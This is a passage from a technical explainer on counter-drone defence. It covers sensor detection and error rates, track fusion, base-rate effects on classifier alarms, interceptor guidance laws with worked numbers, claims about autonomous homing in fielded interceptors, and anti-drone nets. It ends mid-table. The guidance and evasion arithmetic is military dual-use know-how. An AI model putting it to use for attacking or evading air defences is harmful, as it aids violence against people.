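A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in 5 seconds. Arapoglou and colleagues give a longer maximum range for microphones, about 300 metres in suitable conditions, but the drone would cover that in only 10 seconds. Microphones therefore give useful warning mainly when the defender can place them well in front of what they protect.

One false alarm every hundred seconds is 36 an hour. Reuter and colleagues found that the software most often misclassified washing machines, chainsaws and insects as drones, each in roughly 15 per cent of the recordings. They suggest that a microphone on its own would need a stricter threshold, but a looser one could work if the alarm only triggers a check by other sensors.

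### Cameras

A camera gives the operator an image to check, and a thermal camera can do so at night because it detects heat. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* (2024) gives the range of a single ordinary camera as roughly 150 metres, and Arapoglou and colleagues cite about 50 metres for some infrared cameras.

The lens strongly affects how many pixels a drone covers at a given distance. On a thermal camera 640 pixels across with a 30-degree field of view, a drone half a metre wide covers about eight pixels at 75 metres. With a 3-degree zoom lens, it covers about eight pixels at 750 metres, but the field of view is so narrow that a radar or an operator has to point the camera at the drone first.

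*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reports tests at the German Aerospace Center of seven versions of YOLO, a widely used family of image-recognition models, on thermal images. The version that missed the fewest drones missed 42 per cent of them, and 37 per cent of its detections were false. Another version, which the researchers studied more closely, missed 22 per cent of drones against the sky and 68 per cent in urban scenes. The miss rate rose from 38 to 65 per cent when a drone's temperature was close to that of its background. The software also mistook aircraft for drones.

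A model can also fail on images from an unfamiliar camera. Lenhard and colleagues trained a model on greyscale thermal images, and it missed 99.9 per cent of the drones in a collection that showed heat in false colours. The scenes and viewing angles also differed, so colour may explain only part of the failure.

All these results come from single frames. Video gives the software many more chances, but a drone that blends into a building in one frame will probably blend into it in the next. Detection with ordinary cameras has similar problems. *UAV-DETR* (2026) reports that its software labelled some birds as drones and missed some small drones against buildings.

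### Combining readings into a track

Software combines the readings from several sensors by predicting where the drone should be and then correcting the prediction. A common method is the Kalman filter, which Dickerson and colleagues used to fuse their radar and radio measurements. Their filter assumed that the drone would keep its present speed and direction until the next reading. In one dimension, the correction is:

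new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 20 metres and a radar reading has one of 10 metres. K is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, so the estimate moves 80 per cent of the way towards the reading. For a radio reading with a typical error of 40 metres, K is 0.2 and the estimate moves 20 per cent of the way.

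The filter also has to reject readings that probably come from another object or a fault. Dickerson and colleagues discarded readings that fell too far from the prediction, along with all radar readings from beyond 800 metres. That cut the radar's average error from 26 to 21 metres but left it covering only 77 per cent of the flight. Fusing in the radio readings restored full coverage but did not reduce the average error further, which was 22 metres.

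The test drone flew mostly in straight lines and carried a transmitter that the receivers could locate. An attacking drone that sent no radio signals would deprive the filter of half its sensors. If the drone swerved suddenly, the filter could reject a correct reading as an error and keep following the old course. Something similar may have happened inside the Fortem radar, whose track was sometimes more than 150 metres off, particularly when the drone turned sharply or slowed down.

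### Putting a label on the track

A classifier is software that labels a track or image as, for example, "drone" or "bird". Tong and colleagues built one that uses only the first five points of a radar track. From these it extracts 15 features, including height, speed and how abruptly the acceleration changes. In a test on 611 real tracks, it recognised 80 per cent of the drones and mislabelled 3.15 per cent of the birds.

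Those percentages correspond to 32 of 40 drones and 18 of 571 birds. The classifier labelled 50 tracks as drones, and only 32 of those labels, or 64 per cent, were correct. Although it seldom mistook a bird for a drone, birds outnumbered drones by about 14 to 1, so even a low error rate produced many false labels.

Waiting for more data helped a little. The radar needed 2 seconds for each scan, so five points took 10 seconds and ten points took 20. With ten points the classifier recognised 84 per cent of the drones, but a drone at 30 metres per second would have flown another 300 metres in the extra 10 seconds. Results got worse with fifteen points, possibly because fewer tracks were long enough to use. A faster computer would hardly help, since the classifier took about 3 milliseconds.

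Adding a second type of sensor can improve classification without a longer wait. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) reports better classification outdoors when the software used radar and sound together.

### Is it a drone, whose is it, and is it attacking?

Sensors can often distinguish drones from other objects, with the error rates given for the tests above. They are much worse at identifying whose drone it is, because both sides may fly the same model.

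Friendly aircraft can identify themselves. Most airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies to a radar's query or broadcasts the aircraft's identity and height. Military identification systems encrypt the query and the reply, so an enemy can't easily imitate a friend. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because equipment fails and most small drones have no transponder. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that it had failed to identify as friendly.

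Civilian drones can be identified by Remote ID, a radio broadcast that works like a number plate. Under the 2021 US rule, the message includes the drone's identity, position, height and speed, and the location of its control station. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (Shoufan and Alkadi, 2021) proposes checking each broadcast against a register of drones and a list of authorised flights. A drone that matches both and keeps to its approved area and time can carry on.

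Shoufan and Alkadi also list innocent reasons why a check might fail. The drone's broadcast module or the defender's receiver may be faulty, a database may be out of date or unreachable, or the operator may have overrun the permitted time or left the approved route. Their system would therefore try to clarify most failed checks before anyone intercepts the drone, but it could allow immediate interception if the drone broadcasts no identity and matches no authorised flight. They tested the design only in simulation, and contacting the drone's operator may take longer than a defender under attack can wait.

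*μDopplerTag* (2026) explores another way to mark friendly drones, using tags that a radar can recognise from their micro-Doppler signature. Air-traffic data helps identify crewed aircraft, because a defender can match a track to a flight plan or to an aircraft controllers are already following. All these methods shorten the list of unknown objects, but those left may include the drone of a hobbyist who forgot to switch on Remote ID as well as an attacker's.

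Software has to use clues such as a drone's course, speed and load to infer whether it is attacking, because no sensor measures that. *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis* (2025) uses radar to estimate how much weight a drone is carrying, but a parcel can weigh as much as a grenade. *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025) notes that an active radio link reveals a lot about a drone's mission, though an attacker can avoid using one.

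*DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a classifier for hostile intent that its developers trained and tested entirely on simulated flights. They acknowledge that real attackers may make false starts or imitate civilian traffic, and they planned field trials with Rwanda's civil aviation authority. Until such trials produce results, the classifier's accuracy against real attackers is unknown. A commander on a front line may decide to treat every approaching unidentified drone as an attacker. That rule may be reasonable, but it depends on the commander's knowledge of the situation, which the sensors don't supply.

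### Why the same classifier can suit a raid and fail at an airport

Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of hostile drones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. This is much better than the bird classifier above, and it answers a harder question. How far a defender can trust its alarms still depends on how many of the objects in the sky are hostile, which statisticians call the base rate. If *p* is the hostile share, then:

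share of alarms that are right = 0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

For 1,000 objects, the average results are:

| Hostile objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |

The top row resembles an airport, where almost everything in the air is harmless. If the classifier triggered a weapon automatically, the weapon would fire at about ten harmless objects for every hostile drone. False alarms at an airport do harm even without a weapon. Wang and colleagues recount how reports of drones near the runway at Gatwick, outside London, disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers in December 2018. The bottom row resembles a large wartime raid, where almost every alarm a defender hesitated over would be a real attacker.

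The defender can increase the share of alarms that are correct without a better classifier. Suppose transponders, Remote ID and flight plans account for 900 of the 999 harmless objects at the airport. The classifier then has to classify only 100 objects, one of them hostile, and half of its alarms are correct instead of 9 per cent.

A second check helps even more if its errors are independent of the first. If a camera with the same error rates has to confirm each alarm, about 91 per cent of the confirmed alarms at the airport are correct, even if none of the 1,000 objects has been ruled out beforehand. However, the pair misses 2 per cent of hostile drones instead of 1. Independence is hard to achieve, because a distant bird that resembles a drone on radar may also resemble one in a blurred image.

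The wartime figure also has a weakness, because it assumes that the classifier flags only 1 per cent of friendly objects. Suppose 100 of the 500 harmless objects in the raid are the defender's own drones, of the same model as the attackers' and with no working identification. A classifier that relies on appearance would flag nearly all of them. The share of correct alarms would fall from 99 to about 83 per cent, and the defender's own drones would cause most of the false alarms.

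## Steering an interceptor without a pilot

Ground sensors can track a drone well enough to send an interceptor towards it, but usually not well enough to hit it. A ground radar typically locates the target to within a few hundred metres, while a hit requires accuracy of about a metre, according to *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026). An automatic interception therefore has two phases. During midcourse guidance, the interceptor uses the track from the ground sensors to fly near the target. During homing, it steers by its own camera or another onboard sensor, known as a seeker.

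The changeover is awkward because the camera has to find the target before homing can begin. The interceptor that van Hamersveld and colleagues built at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands has a camera with a 60-degree field of view. If the interceptor is 300 metres from where the radar places the target, and the radar is wrong by 200 metres to one side, the target is 34 degrees off centre, just outside the picture. From 600 metres, the same error would leave the target in view, but a drone with a wingspan of 1.7 metres would cover only about three pixels. The Delft team had a pilot aim the interceptor at the target, and switched on the automatic controller only after the camera had detected something.

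### Constant bearing means collision

Sailors learn that if another ship stays on the same compass bearing while it gets closer, the two ships will collide. If the line between the ships, called the line of sight, shortens without rotating, all of their relative motion is along that line and is bringing them together.

An interceptor can use the same rule to cause a collision. Whenever the line of sight starts to rotate, the interceptor accelerates sideways to stop the rotation. Missile designers have used this method, proportional navigation, for decades:

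sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

The designer chooses N, and *Precise Interception Flight Targets by Image-based Visual Servoing of Multicopter* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical range of 2 to 6. If N is 4, the closing speed is 60 metres per second and the line of sight rotates at 0.05 radians per second (about 3 degrees per second), the interceptor must accelerate sideways at 12 metres per second squared. That is about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, and a multirotor would have to bank at about 51 degrees to achieve it without losing height.

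If the target is 120 metres away at that moment, it is drifting sideways at 6 metres per second relative to the interceptor, and they will pass each other in 2 seconds. If the interceptor did not change course, it would miss by 12 metres.

The reason the correction works is clearest for a target that flies straight at constant speed. Birol (2024), in *Utilizing a Quadcopter For Air-to-Air Interception of a Loitering Munition*, derives the law from the geometry of the two aircraft. In a flat plane, the derivation leads to:

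distance × rate of change of the rotation = (2 − N) × closing speed × rotation rate

If N is greater than 2, the right-hand side has the opposite sign to the rotation, so the rotation dies away. With N at 4, the rotation rate falls in proportion to the square of the remaining distance. When the target is 60 metres away, the line of sight rotates at 0.0125 radians per second and the interceptor needs an acceleration of only 3 metres per second squared. The interceptor therefore turns hardest early and flies almost straight at the end. Without steering, N is effectively zero and the rotation rate quadruples each time the distance halves, so a pilot heading for a near miss may not notice the error until it is too late to correct.

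A simpler method, pure pursuit, keeps the interceptor's nose pointed at the target's current position. The interceptor usually ends up chasing the target from behind, which works well if it is much faster. It flies farther than necessary against a crossing target, and it can need to turn very sharply when close to the target.

### Where proportional navigation breaks down

The formula can give an acceleration that the aircraft can't achieve. The multirotor in *High-Speed Interception Multicopter Control by Image-based Visual Servoing* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) could accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared. In the case above, an interceptor with that limit could move only 10 metres sideways in 2 seconds and would miss by 2 metres.

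If the target turns with a steady sideways acceleration, the interceptor must reach N ÷ (N − 2) times that acceleration, which is twice as much for an N of 4 and three times as much for an N of 3. A higher N lowers this requirement but magnifies every error in the measured rotation.

A target that turns late can evade an equally agile interceptor. Suppose the target starts turning at 10 metres per second squared half a second before impact. It ends up 1.25 metres off its old course. An interceptor that responds 0.15 seconds later with the same acceleration moves only 0.6 metres, so it passes about 0.6 metres from its aim point. It may still hit a Shahed's wing, but it could miss a small quadcopter.

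Cheap cameras cause a further problem, because proportional navigation depends on how fast the target's direction changes, and small errors in direction become large errors in that rate. In their simulator, van Hamersveld and colleagues assumed a typical error of 8 pixels, or 0.007 radians on their camera, in locating a target 100 metres away. Calculating the rate from two images taken 0.04 seconds apart would typically give an error of about 0.26 radians per second, five times the true rate in the worked case. Smoothing the measurements over half a second removes much of this noise, but at 60 metres per second the target comes 30 metres closer in that time.

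The formula also needs the closing speed, which a single camera can estimate only from how quickly the target grows in the picture. The Delft researchers found this estimate too noisy and used the interceptor's own airspeed instead. Guiding a missile is easier because its seeker usually swivels to stay on the target. A camera fixed to the airframe turns whenever the aircraft turns, so combining a delayed picture with a current reading of the aircraft's attitude gives the wrong direction to the target. If the interceptor is rotating at 60 degrees per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds produces a 6-degree error.

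These problems affected the simulated results. Against rapidly accelerating targets, proportional navigation succeeded in 54 per cent of runs and pure pursuit in 62 per cent. A neural network trained by trial and error in the simulator succeeded in 78 per cent. But pure pursuit did best against the fastest targets that flew straight, reaching them in 92 per cent of runs, compared with 70 per cent for the network, which had trained mostly on slower targets.

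### Steering by the picture

A controller can also steer the interceptor using the target's position in the image, without calculating where the target is in space. Engineers call this image-based visual servoing. It avoids errors from estimating distance, which a single camera measures much less accurately than direction.

Yang and colleagues, all at Beihang University in Beijing, used this approach for their high-speed experiments. Software on the aircraft finds the target in the camera image. The controller then uses motion sensors to convert the target's pixel position into a direction in the outside world, which separates the target's movement from the aircraft's own tilting. It then tilts the multirotor to accelerate it towards the target, while keeping the target within the camera's 120-degree field of view. Doing both is hard because a multirotor has to lean forward to speed up, and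 its camera leans with it.

The researchers also had to compensate for a delay of around 0.1 seconds, which can put the aim out by 2 metres at 20 metres per second. Their filter keeps a short record of the aircraft's movements. When a delayed picture arrives, it corrects its estimate for the moment the camera took the picture, then replays the recorded movements to bring the estimate up to date. In sets of 50 simulated flights, this reduced the radius containing half the attempts from 0.41 to 0.33 metres.

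In outdoor flights, the multirotor hit a stationary red balloon at several speeds up to 21 metres per second (76 kilometres per hour). It reached 10.5 metres per second against a balloon that another drone carried in a circle at 6 metres per second. A comparison controller that first estimated the target's position in three dimensions lost sight of a floating balloon and missed.

*Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports hit rates from a later Beihang experiment with a winged quadcopter. Its guidance method copies a habit of expert FPV pilots, who keep a target near the centre of the picture horizontally but let it move a long way up or down. This lets them pitch the aircraft hard without losing the target. The researchers' earlier controller kept the target inside a cone around the camera's axis,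 which could cut the available thrust by up to half in some directions.

The target was a balloon hanging from a second quadcopter, in winds of 3 to 8 metres per second. In the harder trials, a person flew that quadcopter along unpredictable escape routes.

| Towing drone | Starting distance | Hits with earlier method | Hits with new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 20–30 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
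| Hovering | 30–50 m | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Flying at 6–8 m/s | 30–50 m | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Flying at 6–8 m/s | 50–70 m | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Flying at 6–8 m/s | 70 m or more | No result given | 3 of 5 |

Liu and colleagues report a 71 per cent success rate against the moving target, but their counts add up to 16 hits in 21 attempts, or 76 per cent. The improvement at 50 to 70 metres is large, though the winged airframe may account for part of it. In the two interceptions the researchers describe in detail, the interceptor's top speeds were only 8.9 and 10.8 metres per second, compared with about 56 metres per second for a Shahed flying at 200 kilometres per hour.

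Related methods have also worked in real flights. Yan and colleagues' combination of image-based steering and proportional navigation hit the target more than 80 per cent of the time in winds below 4 metres per second. *A Fast Initialization Method for Neural Network Controllers* (2025) reports successful flights by a neural network trained only on artificial data.

Onboard computing can limit these methods. According to *Project SCOUT* (2026), an earlier autonomous drone hunter could process only 8 pictures a second, and its detection accuracy fell to 77 per cent against cluttered backgrounds, so it often lost its target. At a closing speed of 60 metres per second, a target comes 7.5 metres nearer between pictures.

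### A test against a target that dodged

The Delft flights were closer to a real interception because the target was a fixed-wing drone whose pilot was trying to get away. The interceptor was the same model, fitted with a hobby autopilot and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It could reach about 40 metres per second, while the target flew at roughly 15. The neural network controlled the throttle and control surfaces directly.

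The team first inserted an artificial moving target into the camera's data, and the interceptor came within 3 metres of it in four of eight attempts. Against the real drone, the team counted three of six engagements as successful. Both pilots took over shortly before impact to save the aircraft, so no collision confirmed these successes. Camera images from the three successful passes show the drones about 3, 6 and 8 metres apart, though they probably came closer than that in two of them. An explosive interceptor might have destroyed the target on such a pass, but one that rams its target would have had to steer accurately for a moment longer.

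In one failed engagement, the interceptor chased a bird or another aircraft instead of the target drone. The people on the ground had checked the camera feed before switching on the controller, and they had also taken the object for the target. The software then lost track of it for 3.7 seconds, but the interceptor kept flying towards its predicted position. This helps when the camera briefly loses a real target, but it can also keep an interceptor flying towards the wrong object for some time. A human check before homing gives little protection if the person has only the same poor picture that the software uses.

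### What pilots still do in interceptors in service

Interceptors armies can buy today are much faster than the university aircraft, and their makers divide the work between software and people in different ways. Merops is an American system from Project Eagle, a venture of former Google head Eric Schmidt. Its interceptor, Surveyor, is a propeller aircraft about a metre long. Sting is the Ukrainian quadcopter that pilots have also flown over long distances. MARSS, a company with operations in Monaco and Britain, makes an interceptor that rams its target and can fly again if it survives.

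| Interceptor | Top speed | Approximate unit cost | Way of stopping the target | Automatic part | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merops Surveyor | 282 km/h | $15,000 | Ramming or a small warhead | Can home in by itself if jamming cuts its links | A pilot can steer it throughout while the links work |
| Sting | 343 km/h | $2,100 | Explosive charge | Can finish the attack after locking on | A pilot flies the approach and finds the target |
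| MARSS Interceptor-MR | 288 km/h | $30,000–40,000 | Ramming | Homing, and another attempt after a miss | An operator can call off the attack and recall it |

Surveyor can home in on heat, radio signals or radar returns. The pilot can hand over steering to the software, but a Merops crew still consists of a commander, a pilot and two technicians, who need about two weeks of training.

Sting depends more on its pilot, who uses a thermal camera to find the target and bring the interceptor close enough for a lock. The manufacturer, Wild Hornets, has since developed Sting S, a faster version. According to Katola, it moved towards mass production in September 2026 after its first kills against jet-powered drones.

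MARSS has automated the most. The Interceptor-MR finds its target with an infrared camera and aims for the front or underside. It stops its motors just before impact so the propellers can fold away, then restarts them. The company also offers a smaller, fully automatic model for the last-ditch defence of armoured vehicles. It reacts in less than three seconds. Its range is only 1 kilometre, so a supervisor would have little time to intervene.

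*A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Zirka, another Ukrainian interceptor, uses vision software on a cheap computer to detect a drone, track it and steer towards it, while the crew mostly controls the closing speed. This arrangement brought down a jet-powered Shahed. On the American Bumblebee, by contrast, software handles most of the speed control. "Autonomous homing" can therefore leave a person with quite different work depending on the interceptor.

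### How well does autonomous homing work?

MARSS says its Interceptor-MR has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its target. *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor* (2026), a company press release carried by sUAS News, advertises a speed of 450 kilometres per hour and automatic repeat attacks after a miss. Neither claim is much use to a buyer without knowing the number of attempts, the target's behaviour and the weather.

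Lange, the developer who tests interceptors, writes on techwars (2026) that most interceptor demonstrations bring down few or no target drones, and calls this an industry secret. Lange blames cheap sensors and software that "tend to fool themselves or simply glitch", and buyers who know too little about computer vision to notice. Lange also points out that Ukraine still employs thousands of interceptor pilots and crews, which would make little sense if autonomous homing worked as well as some advertisements suggest.

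Lange names no demonstrations and gives no counts, so "most" is hard to check. There are counterexamples, such as a successful Ukrainian demonstration of Sting against a Banshee target drone in Denmark in October 2025. But van Hamersveld and colleagues also describe current interceptors as mostly under manual control during the final approach, and their tests produced the kinds of error Lange describes. The Bumblebee's repeated misses at Fort Benning are further evidence from outside company marketing, although they came from one event.

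Combat totals look much better. Merops had reportedly destroyed more than 1,900 Russian drones by November 2025, and the United States bought about 13,000 of its interceptors within eight days for the Iran war. Stings destroyed more than 15,500 Russian drones in the year to September 2026, by the manufacturer's count. These totals are strong evidence that interceptor drones are useful weapons, but weak evidence about autonomy, because they combine kills by pilots with kills by software and leave out the interceptors that missed.

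In November 2026, sources in Romania's defence ministry told the news site G4Media that Merops had proved ineffective and had failed to shoot down drones in a recent incident. The site's account doesn't establish whether the homing software was at fault. Crews may have received the radar track too late or had no chance to launch.

A useful trial would record every launch, who or what was steering at each stage, and how the target flew. The approach angle alone can change the result. In the Delft simulations, the neural network succeeded in 83 per cent of chases from behind but only 47 per cent of approaches at 45 degrees. Honest demonstrations of the same interceptor could therefore give buyers very different impressions, depending on the angle chosen.

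Even a low hit rate may be acceptable if the interceptor is cheap and the target is slow. If only one Sting in five hit, each kill would cost about $10,500 in interceptors, well below the estimated $35,000 cost of a Shahed. Surveyor, at $15,000, would have to hit about 43 per cent of the time to cost less per kill than the Shahed it destroys. A defender facing an FPV a few hundred metres away can't rely on this calculation, because the drone may arrive before a second interceptor can reach it.

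## Catching drones in nets

Interceptors may not reach a truck near the front in time, so both armies hang nets in advance on the most dangerous roads in eastern Ukraine. Several kinds of interceptor also use nets, which their makers present as a gentler way to stop a drone than shooting it.

### Nets over roads

The idea of catching drones in nets seems to have begun with an accident. A video from December 2022 shows a Russian Lancet, a one-way attack drone, lying undetonated on the camouflage netting of a parked Ukrainian tank, according to the Indian news site Firstpost. The first publicly known road nets were separate Russian nets stretched over the road near Bakhmut in the summer of 2023, according to Militarnyi's *Russians scale up the use of nets against drones*. By February 2025, Russian engineers had built a continuous mesh tunnel 2 kilometres long between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar,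 according to TWZ's *Russians Erect Mesh Net ‘Tunnel’ Over A Mile Long*.

Ukrainian engineers drive metal piles into the ground beside a road, then stretch netting over the road and down the sides. The South China Morning Post's *Ukraine installs anti-drone nets over roads to protect frontline supply routes* describes soldiers using four-metre poles in the Donetsk region. Michigan Public's *Ukraine strings nets over cities* (2026) reports that nylon nets cover the streets of Izium and the highway out of town.

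An FPV drone that dives at a vehicle tangles its propellers in the mesh, whether the pilot steers by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. The nets also spoil the pilot's aim and weaken munitions dropped from above, according to *Trucks were simply burning on the road* (2026) by ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency. Nets can protect buildings too. On 1 December 2026, NV's *Russian drone gets caught in protective netting outside Kharkiv apartment window* (2026) reported that a net over a window had caught a reconnaissance drone.

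A fixed net needs no radar, track or classifier, and nobody has to approve an engagement. A net above the command vehicle in the earlier example would work even if the radar detected the drone too late for any interceptor. It would catch friendly drones just as easily as hostile ones, but their pilots can learn where the nets are and avoid them.

Lieutenant Colonel Maksym Kravchuk, a spokesman for Ukraine's military engineers, said that netting offers no 100 per cent guarantee but forces the enemy to use more drones on each target. A warhead that explodes on a net four metres up is only about 2.5 metres above the roof of a car, so fragments may reach the people inside. Calibre Defence notes that netting is also unlikely to affect artillery.

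It is hard to tell how many attacks the nets prevent. ArmyInform cites "more than one" drone caught on the road it describes, which doesn't show how many got through. Both armies keep building nets even though the work exposes their engineers to attack, which is better evidence that the nets are useful. Ukrainian crews cover up to 3 kilometres of road a day, protected by jammers and mobile air-defence groups, and sometimes have to run and hide in the trees.

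### What fixed nets cost and how they fail

Netting in the Kherson region costs roughly $40,000 per kilometre, according to a regional official cited in Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front* (2026). The same money would buy 19 Sting interceptors, which can each destroy at most one drone but can defend any target within reach, not just the road beneath a net.

Upkeep adds to the cost. ArmyInform says the nets need no complex or expensive maintenance, but Militarnyi describes constant maintenance and repair, which fits the official repair figures better. Ukrainian crews restored 55 kilometres of structures in February 2026, according to *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. They restored another 38 kilometres of damaged sections in May, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has built 822 kilometers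 of anti-drone road tunnels* (2026).

Some of the damage comes from the weather. Kabachynskyi reports in *The Last Thing Standing Between Civilians and Russian FPV Drones* that engineers first used a fine mesh, which collected thick ice in the first hard frosts and collapsed under the weight. They switched to larger openings and stronger supports, but the openings must still be small enough to stop the smallest FPV.

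Russian forces also burn holes in the nets so FPV drones can enter the tunnels. Once a drone is inside, the driver has little room to swerve and no way off the road. Kabachynskyi reports that the main rule for drivers, even under the nets, is to go faster.

People on foot can be worse off inside a net tunnel. A soldier or reporter who hears a drone wants to run into the woods, where drones have trouble flying, but first has to find or cut a hole in the net, according to an account from the Donbas carried by the American broadcaster KEYT.

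The largest gap is road without a net. Ukraine installed 534 kilometres of netting in 2025 and planned another 4,000 for 2026, according to ArmyInform's *In 2025, the State Special Transport Service installed more than 534 km* (2026). By 16 November 2026, the total since April 2025 was just over 2,200 kilometres, according to UNN's *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026). That implies about 1,670 kilometres were installed in 2026, roughly 42 per cent of the plan, with six weeks left in the year.

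Money may be one reason. At Kherson's price, 4,000 kilometres would cost $160 million. The extra 1.6 billion hryvnias (about $36 million) that the defence ministry announced would pay for roughly 900 kilometres. The government still approved a strategy in October that makes anti-drone protection of routes a national priority through 2028, according to *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* (Mukhina, 2026).

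### Firing a net from the ground

A net that has to reach a drone in the air brings back the problems of detection, aim and timing. With a ground launcher, a soldier or police officer aims at the drone and fires a canister, which releases the net near the target. Weights at the corners pull the net open, and the mesh wraps around the propellers. The British company OpenWorks Engineering says its shoulder-fired SkyWall 100 has a range of about 100 metres. Some of its canisters carry a parachute so that the captured drone comes down slowly instead of falling.

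The net has to open at the right moment. If it opens much too late, it reaches the drone as a bundle, and if it opens much too early, air resistance slows it before it arrives. If the corner weights move outwards at 10 metres per second, a net 3 metres across takes 0.15 seconds to open, during which a canister flying at 50 metres per second covers 7.5 metres.

A drone that changes course causes a larger error. At the same 50 metres per second, the canister takes two seconds to travel 100 metres. An aiming device can allow for the drone's present speed, but if the drone begins to turn at 10 metres per second squared as the canister leaves, it will be 20 metres from the predicted point by the time the canister arrives. The net reaches only 1.5 metres from its centre, so the flight must take less than 0.55 seconds, which limits the range to about 27 metres.

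An FPV drone at 30 metres per second covers those 27 metres in 0.9 seconds. Loading another canister takes longer than that, so the shooter gets one attempt at a dodging attacker. A quadcopter hovering over a prison yard is a much easier target because the shooter has time to aim, reload if necessary and check whose drone it is.

With a shoulder-fired launcher, the human is in the loop, since the person who identifies the drone also pulls the trigger.

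### Firing a net from another drone

An interceptor can carry the launcher close to the target, so the net spends less time in flight. Soldiers of Ukraine's Pomsta brigade have fitted small drones with net launchers and flown them over a forest in the Luhansk region. One crew shot down 100 Russian drones in five weeks, according to a soldier quoted in RFE/RL's *How Ukraine Uses Net-Firing Drones To Snag Russian UAVs*. The count comes from the crew and leaves out failed attempts. The soldiers' videos show nets stopping drones that were hovering above wounded infantrymen, so the total is better evidence that nets work against hovering drones than against fast ones.

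In these interceptions a pilot flies the drone. Making the launch automatic is harder, because software has to predict where a flexible net will go. Zheng, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Cooperative MAV-Capturing-MAV*, report an experiment at Westlake University in China that did this with three cooperating drones. (MAV stands for micro aerial vehicle.)

Each pursuer was a DJI M300, a large commercial quadcopter, carrying a swivelling camera, an onboard computer and a net gun tilted 45 degrees downwards. Distance is hard to judge with a single camera, so the pursuers shared their positions and the direction from each of them to the target, and each used this to work out where the target was. They then spread out in a circle around the target and flew along with it.

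The pursuers could easily have mistaken each other for the target. To prevent this, each one calculated where its partners should appear in its own image and ignored any detection that overlapped those areas. This method relies on positions received by radio, so it would not protect a friendly drone from outside the team.

The software had to predict the net's flight quickly to decide when to fire. The net had 361 knots and four corner weights, and simulating all 365 points took far too long for use in the air, so Zheng and colleagues simulated only the four corners. The corners' paths enclose the region that the open net will sweep through, and the software checked whether the target was inside it. A pursuer fired only after the target had stayed in the region for at least half a second, so that a brief error in the position estimate could not trigger a launch. In a more detailed simulation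 of one shot, the net was in the air for about a quarter of a second.

The half-second rule limits how fast the target can move relative to the pursuer. If the capture region were 5 metres deep, a target crossing it at more than 10 metres per second would leave before the net gun fired. The pursuers avoid this by matching the target's speed. An M300 can fly at about 23 metres per second, so it could not match an FPV drone flying at 30.

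In the outdoor tests, the target was a DJI Mavic flying in a circle with a radius of 10 metres at 4 metres per second. The system caught it in 11 of 17 trials, or 65 per cent. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent. The course was also easy, because it required a sideways acceleration of only 1.6 metres per second squared, well below what a multirotor can manage.

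Zheng and colleagues do not explain the six misses individually, but they write that failures typically happen when the target escapes the region between the four corners. A gust or a sudden turn could cause this after the net has left the gun, when the software can no longer correct for it.

A person at the ground station could watch the pursuit and choose among six control modes. In shooting mode, the pursuer fired without human approval. The person was therefore on the loop at most, and the half second before launch was too short for a useful veto.

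An interceptor with a net gun uses up a net when it misses and may have to land to reload. It must also fly slowly enough to launch the net safely. Because of these limits, a team at the Czech Technical University in Prague hung an open net beneath the interceptor instead of using a net gun.

### Carrying an open net

A net hanging beneath an interceptor needs no time to spread, and the interceptor can try again after a miss for as long as its battery lasts. The interceptor's reach is only the size of the net, so it has to fly just above the target and drag the mesh across it. A captured drone stays in the net, and the interceptor can carry it away if it is light enough.

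In *Towards Safe Mid-Air Drone Interception*, Pliska, Vrba and colleagues (2024) built an interceptor on a 16-kilogram multirotor about 1.6 metres across, with a 2-by-3-metre net beneath it. The interceptor found its target with a lidar, which uses laser pulses to measure distance and direction.

An error of just 0.011 radians (0.6 degrees) in the interceptor's estimate of its own tilt still shifts the apparent position of a target 25 metres away by about 28 centimetres. The researchers' tracking software therefore gave less weight to the lidar readings whenever the interceptor was rotating quickly. It also ran two predictions in parallel, one assuming a steady speed and the other a steady acceleration, and gave more weight to whichever fitted the latest readings better. Together, these changes cut the error in the target's estimated speed during hard manoeuvres from 0.86 metres per second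 with a simple constant-speed filter to 0.54 metres per second.

The other problem was turning back after a miss. Proportional navigation barely steers an interceptor that is flying straight away from its target, because the line of sight isn't rotating. Missile designers can usually ignore this, since a missile rarely gets a second attempt. Pliska and colleagues added a pull towards the target that grows with distance, then simulated 500 pursuits of 100 seconds each, along 100 different target paths.

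The method reached the target after 5.9 seconds on average and made 24 successful passes per pursuit. The best rival method took 8.2 seconds and made 18 passes. Pure pursuit took 32 seconds and never succeeded on 28 per cent of the paths.

These simulations gave the interceptor the target's exact position. The passes became less accurate when it had to rely on its own sensor:

| Test of the Prague method | Target's speed | Successful passes | Average distance from net's centre |
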